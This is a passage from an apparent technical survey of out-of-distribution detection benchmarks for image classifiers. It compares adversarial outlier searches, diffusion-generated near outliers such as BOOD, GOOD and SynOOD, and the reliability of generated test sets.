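Yoon and colleagues first tried the search on three detectors known to be weak on blurry, plain images, and it found such images. They then tested detectors that separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN well. The table gives the AUROC for six of them. The "Pixel noise" search can change each pixel value by at most 1% of its full range.

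| Detector | Unmodified SVHN | Pixel noise | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI (features learned by contrasting images with transformed copies) | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier exposure (classifier trained to be unconfident on extra outliers) | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ATOM (classifier trained on hard outliers and on attacks) | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
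| SNGP (classifier designed to be less certain far from the training data) | 99.4% | 9.6% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| GOOD (classifier trained to withstand pixel noise) | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |

The first five detectors score within half a point of each other on unmodified SVHN, but their scores differ by 72 points under the StyleGAN2 search. Training a detector against noise doesn't protect it against other changes. Pixel noise barely lowers ATOM's score, but the StyleGAN2 search lowers it by 38 points, and GOOD scores lower under the affine search than under noise.

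Mahalanobis distance scores low under the colour search because it accepts pink and cyan images with high confidence. Its score of 99.3% on unmodified SVHN overstates its performance, because Yoon and colleagues used 1,000 SVHN images to set its layer weights. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored only 79.6% before any search.

Another measure counts how many of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images get a lower outlier score than the most convincing outlier. Under StyleGAN2, the count averaged 6,866 for CSI, 1,774 for outlier exposure, 2 for Mahalanobis distance and 0 for SNGP. To reject every outlier that the search found, CSI would have to reject about 31% of the CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure about 82%, and Mahalanobis distance and SNGP practically all of them.

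We can also use these counts to estimate how much further AUROC could fall. All the StyleGAN2 chains search the same space, so with unlimited time each would find the same lowest-scoring image. AUROC would then be the share of CIFAR-10 images that score lower than this image, which is at most about 69% for CSI, 18% for outlier exposure and 0% for SNGP. The figures in the table are higher partly because the search stopped before every chain had found this image.

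The CelebA results show a similar sign. CSI's AUROC rose slightly under the affine search, from 89.0% to 89.2%, even though the search could leave the images unchanged. Either the search missed some of the worst cases or the two figures come from different images.

The StyleGAN2 model also doesn't always keep the images plausible. Yoon and colleagues found that the search sometimes reached codes that produce noise instead of a house number. They did not see this when sampling from the generator in the usual way. They couldn't prevent it and kept the images, since noise is clearly not a CIFAR-10 class, so the labels are still correct. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore come from noise rather than plausible images, but they don't report how many of the images were noise.

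The results also depend on the starting dataset. CSI was the most robust detector on SVHN, but on CelebA the StyleGAN2 search reduced it to 48.4%, while ATOM did best with 77.1%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the outlier datasets, and that even a perfect result under EvG wouldn't guarantee that a detector rejects every outlier. Their 2022 experiments don't include Vision Transformers, which they suspected would also be vulnerable.

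### Which failures transfer

Yoon and colleagues also tested detectors on the worst cases found for other detectors. Many of these images fooled Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder-based NAE. Failures also transferred fairly well between similar methods, such as outlier exposure and GOOD, which are classifiers with the same structure, and CSI and SSD, which both learn features without labels. But CSI and outlier exposure could each detect the images that fooled the other.

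A fixed test set made from one detector's failures would therefore be unfair. Images that outlier exposure fails on would also be hard for similar classifiers but easy for CSI, much as ImageNet-O is harder for the ResNet-50 used to build it than for other networks. Pooling the failures of many detectors would reduce this bias, but a new detector would still have an advantage because no search had targeted it.

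EvG avoids the problem by running a new search for each detector, as Galil and colleagues select separate outlier classes for each classifier. The variation model and the budget stay the same, but the images differ. Comparing a new detector with published results requires repeating the whole search, and chance affects the outcome. For ROWL, another classifier in the comparison, the count of lower-scoring CIFAR-10 images under StyleGAN2 was 260, with a standard error of 179 over five runs.

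### Transformations that should keep the label

EvG only tests whether a detector rejects outliers. AUROC compares the altered house numbers with unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector could do well simply by rejecting anything rotated or recoloured. To catch this, one has to transform in-distribution images, which the detector should still accept. The Pix2Pix generator for shifted images also works on in-distribution images, but there are several other ways to produce or find such changes:

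- Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a fixed list of changes and test detectors on the results.
- Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, search for the sequence of colour changes that most reduces a classifier's accuracy.
- Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, train a small network to change images so that a classifier fails. They call the method ALT.
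- Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, use reinforcement learning to decide where to add noise or blur.

| Work | What the method learns or searches for | What limits the changes | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues (EvG) | A code for each test outlier | The variation model | The detector accepts an outlier |
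| Khazaie and colleagues | Nothing | A fixed list of changes | An in-distribution image gets a more outlier-like score |
| Volpi and Murino | One sequence of changes for all images | The available changes and the length of the sequence | The classifier predicts the wrong class |
| Gokhale and colleagues (ALT) | The weights of an image-changing network | The number of training steps and a smoothness penalty | The classifier predicts the wrong class |
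| Sarkar and colleagues | A policy for placing patches of noise or blur | The total pixel change and the number of steps | The classifier predicts the wrong class |

#### Detectors that reject a rotated aeroplane

Khazaie and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, and five other changes, including flips, crops and 90° rotations. In one experiment, they treated CIFAR-10's aeroplane class as in-distribution and the other nine classes as outliers. When they added aeroplanes rotated by 90° to the in-distribution images, CSI's AUROC fell from 89.82% to 52.12%. The AUROCs of three other detectors fell by between 4.59 and 16.78 points.

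CSI uses transformed training images as examples of outliers, which Khazaie and colleagues blame for its tendency to reject unusual in-distribution images. Yoon and colleagues say that similar transformations in its training probably explain its good results under the affine and colour searches. The two explanations are compatible, because a detector that reacts strongly to rotation will correctly reject a tilted house number but wrongly reject a tilted aeroplane. This is only a plausible reading, since the two experiments used CSI in different settings, but it suggests that a high score under EvG can come from sensitivity to the transformation itself.

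Detectors that use pretrained features had similar problems. Khazaie and colleagues scored images by their distance to the nearest training image in the feature space of a ResNet-152. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC fell from 89.46% to 68.40% when they added the five non-corruption changes. Scaling every feature vector to length one raised it to 90.86%. Much of the drop therefore seems to have come from the length of the vectors, so some of these failures may be easy to fix.

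#### One sequence for the whole dataset

Volpi and Murino have 211 image changes to choose from, counting each strength, such as each brightness level, separately. This gives $211^3$, or about 9.4 million, possible sequences of three. They apply the same sequence to all the images and look for the sequence that gives the lowest accuracy across them. This is more like a change of lighting or camera than EvG is, because EvG can choose a different change for each image.

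The evolutionary search starts with ten random sequences of transformations, favours those that reduce accuracy most, recombines parts of them and occasionally replaces a transformation at random. On MNIST, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 12.2%. On CIFAR-10, with sequences of five transformations, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 56.5%, although the result varied a lot between training runs.

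Most random sequences lowered accuracy much less. In a sample of 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 brought the MNIST classifier below a certain accuracy, but the evolutionary search found a sequence that did so after about 310 trials. By the earlier formula, 310 independent draws would include such a sequence only about 27% of the time.

Volpi and Murino acknowledge that nothing in the search forces the transformed images to keep their content, so they rely on simple colour changes and short sequences to preserve it. This worked less well for a face detector, whose accuracy fell from 87.8% to 70.5% with sequences of three changes and to 17.4% with five. They observed that the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had become hard to see, so some of these failures may be reasonable responses to a damaged image.

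#### Learned image changes

ALT can make much more complicated changes. Its image-changing network $g$ has five convolutional layers, and Gokhale and colleagues restart it from random weights $\phi$ for every batch of images. They then train it for a few steps, usually ten, to maximise

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(g(x;\phi)),\,y) - L_{\text{TV}}(g(x;\phi))$$

Here $f$ is the classifier. The first term is its loss on the true label $y$, and the second penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. Nothing directly limits how far the image may move from the original or checks that it still shows the same class.

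Gokhale and colleagues use these images to train classifiers, not to test them. On PACS, a dataset of the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on one style and tested on the others. Average accuracy rose from 54.3% with ordinary training to 63.6% with ALT alone. Training would probably not have helped this much if the changes usually made the original labels wrong, so the gain is indirect evidence that many of the images keep their labels. It doesn't show how many do, and one would need to know that before using ALT as a benchmark.

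Sarkar and colleagues divide an image into square patches and measure how much adding or removing a distortion in each patch changes the probability of the true class. The learned policy then chooses where to add distortion and where to remove it. Its reward is the probability that moves to other classes, divided by the change in pixel distance. The process stops when the classifier makes a mistake, the steps run out or, for a graded benchmark, the distortion reaches a chosen level.

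Placing the distortion carefully makes it much more damaging to accuracy. At the highest severity on ImageNet, the searched images with noise had an average pixel distance of 58.8 from the originals, compared with 99.3 for ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet images. For blur, the distances were 25.6 and 79.8. The searched images still reduced accuracy more for every classifier tested at this level, including several trained for robustness.

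The failures also transferred well between classifiers. Images made to fool one of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of the other two to between 9% and 20%, where guessing would give 10%. (The paper labels these values as both accuracy and corruption error, but only accuracy makes sense, because the networks under attack have values of zero.) This is compatible with the weak transfer between CSI and outlier exposure, because the three networks are similar in design and trained for the same task. A fixed set of such images could therefore be hard for many convolutional classifiers, but it might not be equally hard for a detector that works in a different way.

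## Diffusion models that produce near outliers

Mukhoti and colleagues' generator was trained only on images of the classifier's own classes, so it could not learn to draw a wolf. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion are trained on vast collections of captioned images and can draw most things that have a name. Several groups have used such models to produce outliers close to a classifier's training data, but their aim was to train better detectors, not to test them. The images would need more work before they could serve as a benchmark.

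A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a real image $x_0$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 and the image disappears. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, and subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean image, written $x_{0|t}$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt, which a language encoder turns into lists of numbers called embeddings. Changing the prompt's embeddings, the starting noise or the path from noise to image can therefore change the result.

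### Changing the prompt: Dream-OOD and BOOD

Du et al. (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, introduced Dream-OOD, which changes the part of the prompt that names the class. It first trains an image encoder so that the features $z$ of an image point in the same direction as the embedding $\Gamma(y)$ of its class name. For a temperature $\tau$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\Gamma(y)^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\Gamma(y_j)^\top z/\tau)}$$

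Du et al. put image features and class names in one space, so a feature can replace the word "hen" in the prompt "a picture of a hen". They sample features from regions of this space where training data are unlikely, and a diffusion model turns these features into images.

An unlikely point is not necessarily close to a boundary between classes, as Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, objected. Their method uses the same space but searches for the boundary:

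1. Start from the feature $z$ of a training image with label $y$ and take steps that raise the classifier's loss $\ell$ on that label:

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z^{(k)}),y)\right)$$

2. Count the steps until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest.
3. Push these features across the boundary and then a little further. Two extra steps worked best.
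4. Put each result into the prompt in place of the class name and generate an image.

Each step changes every coordinate by $\alpha = 0.015$. The boundary separates one training class from another, so the classifier assigns a feature just beyond it to the second class. Liao and colleagues warn that too many extra steps may make the feature in-distribution again, and they saw images gradually turn into other classes as the number of steps grew.

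### Steering the path: GOOD

Slightly changing an embedding can change the image unpredictably. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained in *GOOD* that some images made this way no longer resemble the class at all, while others are indistinguishable from in-distribution images. Their method, also called GOOD, uses an ordinary prompt that names a training class and a classifier that pushes the image away from the training data at every denoising step. The method is unrelated to the noise-trained classifier of the same name in the EvG experiments.

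The push follows the gradient of an outlier score $G$. One choice is the classifier's energy, $E(x)$. The other is the distance from the image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image. Each step becomes

$$x_{t-1} = \text{Denoise}(x_t) + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\nabla_{x_t} G(x_{0|t}) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\mu_t\nabla_{x_{0|t}} G(x_{0|t})$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the noise setting of a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these settings up to step $t$. The first gradient is with respect to the noisy image, and the second is with respect to the estimated clean one. The weights $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ set the strength of the push. Weak pushes leave the image close to its class, while strong ones visibly change its style and content. Gao and colleagues mix 25 combinations of weights for the energy score and seven strengths for the distance score, for a total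 of 23,000 images. Mukhoti and colleagues pooled the output of eleven GANs to get a similar spread.

The energy score tends to make the whole picture abstract, with surreal colours and materials, while the feature distance score keeps the picture realistic but adds unusual textures or poses. In pictures of hens, the changes often affect the comb, feathers and claws.

In a small experiment, Gao and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on only five of its ten classes. On a two-dimensional map of the images, the push moved samples away from the five known classes and towards the unseen ones or the regions in between. This suggests that a generator trained on broader data than the classifier can produce objects the classifier has not seen, as well as distorted versions of those it has, although such a map is only rough evidence.

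### Editing a photograph: SynOOD

SynOOD, the method behind Li and colleagues' adapted CLIP detector, starts from a real training photograph. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists the things in the picture other than its main object. In a photograph of a panda, these might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing. The list becomes the prompt for an inpainting model, a diffusion model that redraws parts of an existing image. This model can redraw any part of the photograph, but it starts from a partly noised copy, so much of the original setting survives.

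A ResNet-50 then scores the new image $x_{\text{syn}}$ by its energy. With $m_{\text{out}}$ a fixed threshold, the loss is

$$L = m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{syn}})$$

Lowering this loss raises the energy. The method adjusts the starting noise, $\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon - r\,\nabla_\epsilon L$, with $r$ the learning rate, and redraws the image, for three rounds. Tracing the gradient back through all 20 denoising steps would be slow, so Li and colleagues use an approximation that skips them. (The paper prints the energy term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that would make the images more typical of the training data.)

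In their examples, an hourglass against a blue background becomes a blue sky with clouds and vines, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting, and a cheeseburger is separated into its ingredients. Yoon et al. (2023), a different group from the one behind EvG, had a similar aim in *Diffusion-Based Semantic-Discrepant Outlier Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They changed the object but preserved the background, and reported an AUROC of 98% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

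### Where realism and nearness come from

Mukhoti and colleagues had to train for realism and perceptual closeness at the same time. The diffusion methods get realism from a pretrained model and use a classifier or its feature space to determine how far the images move.

| Method | What moves images away from the training classes | What keeps them close | What keeps them realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
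| Mukhoti and colleagues | Disagreement between classifiers | LPIPS distance to training images | A discriminator trained on the same data |
| Dream-OOD | Sampling unlikely features | A feature space built around class names | Stable Diffusion |
| BOOD | Steps that raise the classifier's loss | Starting near the boundary and stopping just past it | Stable Diffusion |
| GOOD | Gradients of an outlier score | A prompt that names a training class, and limited push strength | Stable Diffusion |
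| SynOOD | A prompt without the main object, and an energy loss | Starting from a real photograph | Stable Diffusion's inpainting model |

None of the diffusion methods uses a perceptual loss such as LPIPS. SynOOD comes closest to a perceptual constraint because it starts each image from a particular photograph. Starting this way avoids the problem of random pairing, where LPIPS pulls every generated image towards an average. BOOD defines "near" as near the decision boundary of one classifier, so the same image might not count as near with a different classifier.

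Images near a decision boundary also aren't necessarily hard to detect. When two classes tie for the highest probability, neither can exceed 50%, so softmax confidence is low and a detector that uses it flags the image as unusual. GOOD and SynOOD raise the energy directly, which should make their images easier to detect for an energy detector on the guiding classifier. Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. A stronger push moved the energies of the generated images further from those of ordinary validation images. Like the disagreement filter, these methods therefore tend to miss the outliers that a classifier confidently assigns to a training class.

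However, BOOD finds its boundary in feature space. A diffusion model then turns the features into images, which the detector processes with its own network. The images could therefore end up further from the boundary, on either side, than the features they came from.

### What detectors gain from the images

Researchers usually test these methods by training a detector on the generated images and evaluating it on hand-chosen datasets. The table gives averages over four datasets for ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and over five for CIFAR-100. All the ImageNet-100 detectors are ResNet-34 convolutional networks.

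| Detector | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no generated images | 48.68% | 89.46% | 80.19% | 77.07% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76% | 92.02% | 40.31% | 90.15% |
| BOOD | 35.37% | 92.44% | 10.67% | 97.42% |
| GOOD images with the energy score | 30.82% | 92.81% | – | – |
| GOOD images with a new detector score | 17.68% | 96.30% | 19.50% | 94.68% |

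Training on generated images helps in every case, so the images carry useful information about how to separate outliers from the training data. But only part of the headline gain comes from the images, because Gao and colleagues' full method also adds a new detector score that combines energy with feature distance. On ImageNet-100, FPR95 falls by 31 points, of which the images alone account for about 18 and the new score for the rest. The score also sets its weights by comparing the whole test set with held-out in-distribution images, so a detector that has to judge images one at a time couldn't use it in this form.

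The CIFAR-100 figures are harder to compare. Without generated images, Gao and colleagues' classifier had an average FPR95 of 48.31%, versus 80.19% in Liao and colleagues' comparison. Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 table also leaves out BOOD, whose published averages are better than GOOD's.

Liao and colleagues credit BOOD's large gain on CIFAR-100 to finding the boundary, but adding random noise to the features instead already gave an FPR95 of 18.99% and an AUROC of 95.04%, far better than Dream-OOD. The boundary search lowered FPR95 by about eight more points. Pushing randomly chosen features to the boundary, instead of those closest to it, raised FPR95 to 44.26%, so the result also depends heavily on which features are pushed across.

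Near outliers are a more direct test of whether the images describe the edge of the training classes. On ImageNet-100, Liao and colleagues compared BOOD with Dream-OOD on NINCO, the hand-checked test set, and on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark:

| Test set | Dream-OOD, FPR95 | BOOD, FPR95 | Dream-OOD, AUROC | BOOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 57.08% | 54.37% | 89.51% | 89.82% |
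| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 77.29% | 75.48% | 74.77% | 80.82% |

Almost all of BOOD's AUROC gain over Dream-OOD is on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where FPR95 hardly improved. On NINCO, AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. The comparison includes no detector trained without generated images, so it doesn't show how much either method helps against near outliers.

Li and colleagues' baseline is NegLabel, a CLIP detector that compares each image with the ImageNet class names and a list of other words. SynOOD raised its average AUROC on four ImageNet outlier sets by 2.8 points and lowered its FPR95 by 11.1 points. When they fine-tuned on images generated directly from the other words, AUROC rose by only 0.8 points. Generating images from training photographs was therefore much more useful than generating them directly from words. SynOOD's AUROC gain was smaller on OpenOOD's near group, at 2.1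 points.

One of the largest gains was on Places, where AUROC rose from 91.64% to 97.37%. However, the NINCO audit estimated that 59.5% of these scene photographs show an ImageNet class. Even if SynOOD ranked every clean image perfectly, it could reach 97.37% only by giving the contaminated images more outlier-like scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs about 96% of the time. A detector trained to reject pictures whose main object has been replaced by background might well do this. The gain on Places is therefore poor evidence that SynOOD has learned where the ImageNet classes end.

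### Outliers for training and outliers for testing

Outliers used for training only need to improve the detector on average, so some wrong labels may do little harm. In a benchmark, each outlier must be labeled correctly, because the benchmark counts an error whenever a detector accepts one. The diffusion methods have no step that guarantees correct labels. For example, GOOD's images for the CIFAR-100 class "mouse" range from realistic mice to cartoons and symbols. A realistic mouse belongs to the class, so a benchmark that labeled it an outlier would wrongly penalize detectors for accepting it.

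BOOD's images could show the neighbouring class on the other side of the boundary. SynOOD has a different weakness, since the things around the main object may belong to training classes. For example, a photograph of a cheeseburger on a plate could produce the prompt "plate", which is an ImageNet class.

Training does suffer if nearly all the labels are wrong. Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected features without pushing them across the boundary, which presumably gave mostly ordinary pictures of the training classes. A detector trained to reject these images had an AUROC of 7.83%, so it usually scored in-distribution images as more outlier-like than real outliers. The failure was obvious because the test outliers were real, but the detector could have scored well on test images with the same fault.

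People would therefore have to check a generated test set for images of the training classes, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for NINCO. Yoon et al.'s CIFAR-10 outliers would be a practical place to start, because they are public and there are only ten classes to look for.

The images should also be independent of the detectors under test, as should test sets made from one detector's failures. Generated images may be unusually easy or unusually hard for the classifier that guided their generation, depending on the direction of the guidance. Leaving the guiding models out of the comparison would reduce this bias.

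A detector trained on images from one generator should not be tested on images from the same generator, because it could learn the generator's visual traces and score well without recognising any new classes.

### Test anomalies from a half-trained generator

An earlier experiment shows why the labels and the generator matter. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) studied novelty detection, where a detector learns one class as "normal" and should reject everything else. In a first test on real images, PANDA, a detector built on pretrained features, averaged 96.2% AUROC when separating one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine, but only 76.8% when the anomalies came from the nearest CIFAR-100 class. A detector trained on cats may therefore reject cars but still accept a tiger. Mirzae and colleagues chose as "nearest" the class that gave the lowest AUROC, which partly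 explains the drop of about 20 points.

They then made a synthetic test called CIFAR-10-FSDE. They trained a diffusion model on the normal class and stopped early, while its images were still imperfect. With these images as the anomalies, PANDA's AUROC was 57.7%, almost 40 points below its result on the standard task.

It isn't clear how much of this drop is due to a weakness in PANDA. Stopping training early makes the generated images less accurate, but doesn't necessarily move them out of the class. A half-trained generator of horses may still draw recognisable horses, which PANDA should accept. Mirzae and colleagues' results with different stopping points suggest that this is a real risk. They also used the generated images to train their own detector. Its AUROC on the real near classes was 90.0% when the generator stopped at a Fréchet Inception Distance between 30 and 50. When the generator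 was trained until the distance fell below 20, the AUROC was 68.2%, hardly better than the 65.5% without any generated images. The better generator was probably producing too many ordinary pictures of the normal class.

| Test anomalies | Mirzae and colleagues' detector | Best of the other ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest CIFAR-100 class (real images) | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Images from the half-trained diffusion model | 96.4% | 87.4% |
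| Images from StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN | 95.1% | 83.1% |

Their detector did best on the second test, whose images came from the same kind of generator as its training anomalies. This similarity may have given it an unfair advantage, but its lead was even larger on the GAN images. It may have learned to recognise subtle differences from the normal class, or traces that many generators leave. AUROC can't separate these explanations when all the anomalies are generated and all the normal images are photographs. Using a different generator for the test may therefore not be enough. A better design would also pass the in-distribution test images through the generator, so that both groups carry its traces.

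### ImageNet-D: diffusion images as a test set

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang et al., 2024; a different team from the one behind OpenOOD v1.5) uses Stable Diffusion to generate a test set for ordinary classification, with known classes in unusual settings. The classifier should still recognise the object, so in Mukhoti and colleagues' terms these are shifted images, not near outliers.

*ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025), an article for the software company Voxel51, describes how the dataset of the same name was built. The prompts combine each object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Existing classifiers, called surrogate models, are then run on the generated images, and only images that four of them misclassify stay in the set. The final set contains 4,835 images in 113 classes, and 3,764 of the images vary the background.

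All four models might misclassify an image simply because Stable Diffusion failed to draw the object. To catch such cases, 679 crowd workers judged whether they could recognise the object and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. The second question helps when the material is unusual, since a chair is still a chair if one can sit on it. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, repeated some images, and discarded the responses of workers who failed these checks. Agreement was 91.09% on a sample of the images, so most of the labels are probably right.

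Zhang et al. found that the images lowered accuracy by up to 60%. Part of this drop comes from how the images were selected, because the tested models include ResNet classifiers and CLIP, and Sahota lists both types as surrogates. The result is more informative for MiniGPT-4, which answers questions about images and isn't on that list. Requiring four models to fail should at least make the set less biased against any one network than ImageNet-O, which used only a ResNet-50.

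The same procedure could produce an outlier test by generating objects outside the training classes, keeping the images that several detectors classify as in-distribution, and having people check them. The checking would be harder than for ImageNet-D, where workers only had to look for one named object. Here they would have to confirm that no training class appears anywhere in the image. That is manageable for CIFAR-10's ten classes, but for ImageNet they would have to keep 1,000 in mind.

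## Whether generated benchmarks are harder

Mukhoti and colleagues provide most of the evidence that generated outliers are harder than hand-chosen ones. They tested the same classifiers on both, and the classifiers nearly always did worse on the generated images. But a low score can come from a faulty test as well as a weak detector, and some recent sets of ordinary photographs are also very hard.

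### The 2022 results

The table shows selected results from the 2022 version of the paper. The AUROCs use softmax entropy, or predictive entropy for the ensemble. ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16 are Vision Transformers of two sizes. The last row gives expected calibration error (ECE), for which higher is worse.

| Training set | Model | Measure | Standard test images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
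| MNIST | ResNet-18 | AUROC | Fashion-MNIST: 99.16% | Near OoD: 73.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B-16 | AUROC | SVHN: 99.65%; CIFAR-100: 98.33% | Near OoD: 87.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | AUROC | SVHN: 82.66%; CIFAR-10: 81.28% | Near OoD: 57.18% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L-16 | AUROC | ImageNet-O: 91.36% | Near OoD: 84.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | ECE | CIFAR-10-C: 13.71% on average | Shifted: 50.07% |

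The size of the gap depends a lot on the comparison set. The 26-point drop on MNIST looks large mainly because Fashion-MNIST is so easy. CIFAR-100 is a harder comparison set for CIFAR-10, and across ten networks AUROC was still 6 to 13 points lower on the near outliers. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 14 to 23 points lower on near outliers than on CIFAR-10. A single VGG-16 got 51.06%, barely better than guessing.

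The near outliers also left room for improvement, unlike the usual pairs. The best AUROC on near OoD CIFAR-10 was 89.47%, from ViT-L-16 with Mahalanobis distance. The same detector reached 99.17% on CIFAR-100.

### More test sets and detector scores for ImageNet

The 2022 version compared the ImageNet near outliers only with ImageNet-O. In the 2023 workshop version, Mukhoti and colleagues added Textures, OpenImage-O and Species, as well as two convolutional networks and more detector scores. These are the AUROCs for ViT-L-16:

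| Detector | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Near OoD | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.71% | 94.0% | 92.36% | 84.7% | 66.23% |
| Energy | 96.8% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 70.4% |
| Maximum logit | 97.8% | 96.8% | 94.2% | 86.8% | 72.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 99.2% | 98.62% | 95.8% | 88.6% | 77.3% |

The near outliers are harder to detect than Textures and OpenImage-O in all 32 combinations of network and detector that the paper tests. Energy and the maximum logit improve on softmax entropy for this network, but only by about one or two points on near outliers.

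Species, a hand-chosen set, was the hardest in the comparison. It was harder than the near outliers in all 32 combinations, an exception that Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. But this difficulty comes partly from contamination. By the earlier formula, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 71.5% on Species.

ImageNet-O is also slightly harder than the near outliers in five of the twelve convolutional combinations, by at most 1.1 points. The paper's summary does not account for these cases. But the convolutional results are odd in general. ResNet-50 with softmax confidence has an AUROC of 58.2% on OpenImage-O, whereas Yang and colleagues measured an average of 84.6% over 13 convolutional networks with the same score and the same pair of datasets. Some variation between networks is normal, but 26 points is a lot, so the convolutional results probably deserve less weight than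 the transformer ones.

Some of the transformer scores changed between versions too. For ViT-B-32 with softmax entropy, AUROC on ImageNet-O fell from 84.94% in 2022 to 78.94% in 2023, while AUROC on near outliers stayed at 76.98%, so the gap shrank from about eight points to two. For ViT-L-16, the gap grew by one point. The near outliers are still harder for all four transformers, but these changes make the size of the difference less certain.

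### Four causes of a low score

A detector can do badly on generated outliers for at least four reasons, and AUROC alone doesn't distinguish between them.

*The images may be subtle outliers.* Mukhoti and colleagues intend this explanation. Their best evidence is a separate experiment in the 2022 version. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 while also training it to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given an outlier. They then tested it on outliers from TinyImageNet, which it had not seen.

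| Outliers used in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 79.52% |
| SVHN | 78.79% | 80.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.98% | 83.11% |
| Near OoD CIFAR-100 | 78.82% | 84.40% |

Training on the near outliers helped most and reduced accuracy no more than training on SVHN did. Results with a Wide-ResNet were similar. If nearly all the near outliers had been ordinary pictures of the training classes, the training should have done serious damage, as it did when Liao and colleagues trained a detector to reject images that had never crossed the class boundary. So the near outliers carry some information about what lies outside the classes. But training can still work when a minority of the labels are wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how large that minority is.

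*The images may be ambiguous or still show a training class.* A generated digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 makes classifiers disagree, and a person might not know what to call it either, but the benchmark still counts it as an outlier.

The published scores allow a rough calculation of how much contamination would be needed to explain the results. Suppose that a detector does as well on the uncontaminated near outliers as on a hand-chosen set, where its AUROC is $A$. Solving the earlier formula for a contaminated test set then gives the contaminated share $c$:

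$$c = \frac{A - \text{AUROC}_{\text{near}}}{A - 50\%}$$

For ViT-B-16 on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the hand-chosen set, this is (98.33 − 87.00)/(98.33 − 50), or 23%. The results for all ten networks, using softmax entropy, are:

| Training set | Hand-chosen set | Contamination needed, convolutional networks | Contamination needed, Vision Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 17–30% | 23–27% |
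| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 55–96% | 32–40% |

On CIFAR-10, the whole drop could be explained if about a quarter of the outliers were contaminated. That is quite plausible, since the NINCO audit found similar shares in ImageNet-O and Textures, even though people had selected those images. On CIFAR-100, contamination can't be the whole explanation, because it would have to be 32% for one network and 96% for another, and all the networks are tested on the same images. Something else must make the near outliers hard for the convolutional networks.

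The calculation is rough because the disagreement filter favours unusual images. An unusual picture of a dog probably gets a more outlier-like score than a typical one. If so, it would take more contamination to produce the same drop.

*Generator artefacts may affect detection.* A GAN can leave faint textures or patterns that a camera would not produce, and it is hard to predict whether these raise or lower AUROC. Yang and colleagues concluded that many modern detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes, which suggests that artefacts would usually make generated images easier to reject. But the untrained networks in their experiments treated noisy images as in-distribution, so some artefacts could make generated images harder to reject.

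A useful control would be to run the detectors on images from an ordinary BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10 without the perceptual and semantic terms. These images should mostly show training classes, so an AUROC far from 50% would suggest that artefacts affect the detectors' scores. Mukhoti and colleagues trained such a BigGAN and measured its Fréchet Inception distance, but they report no AUROC for its images.

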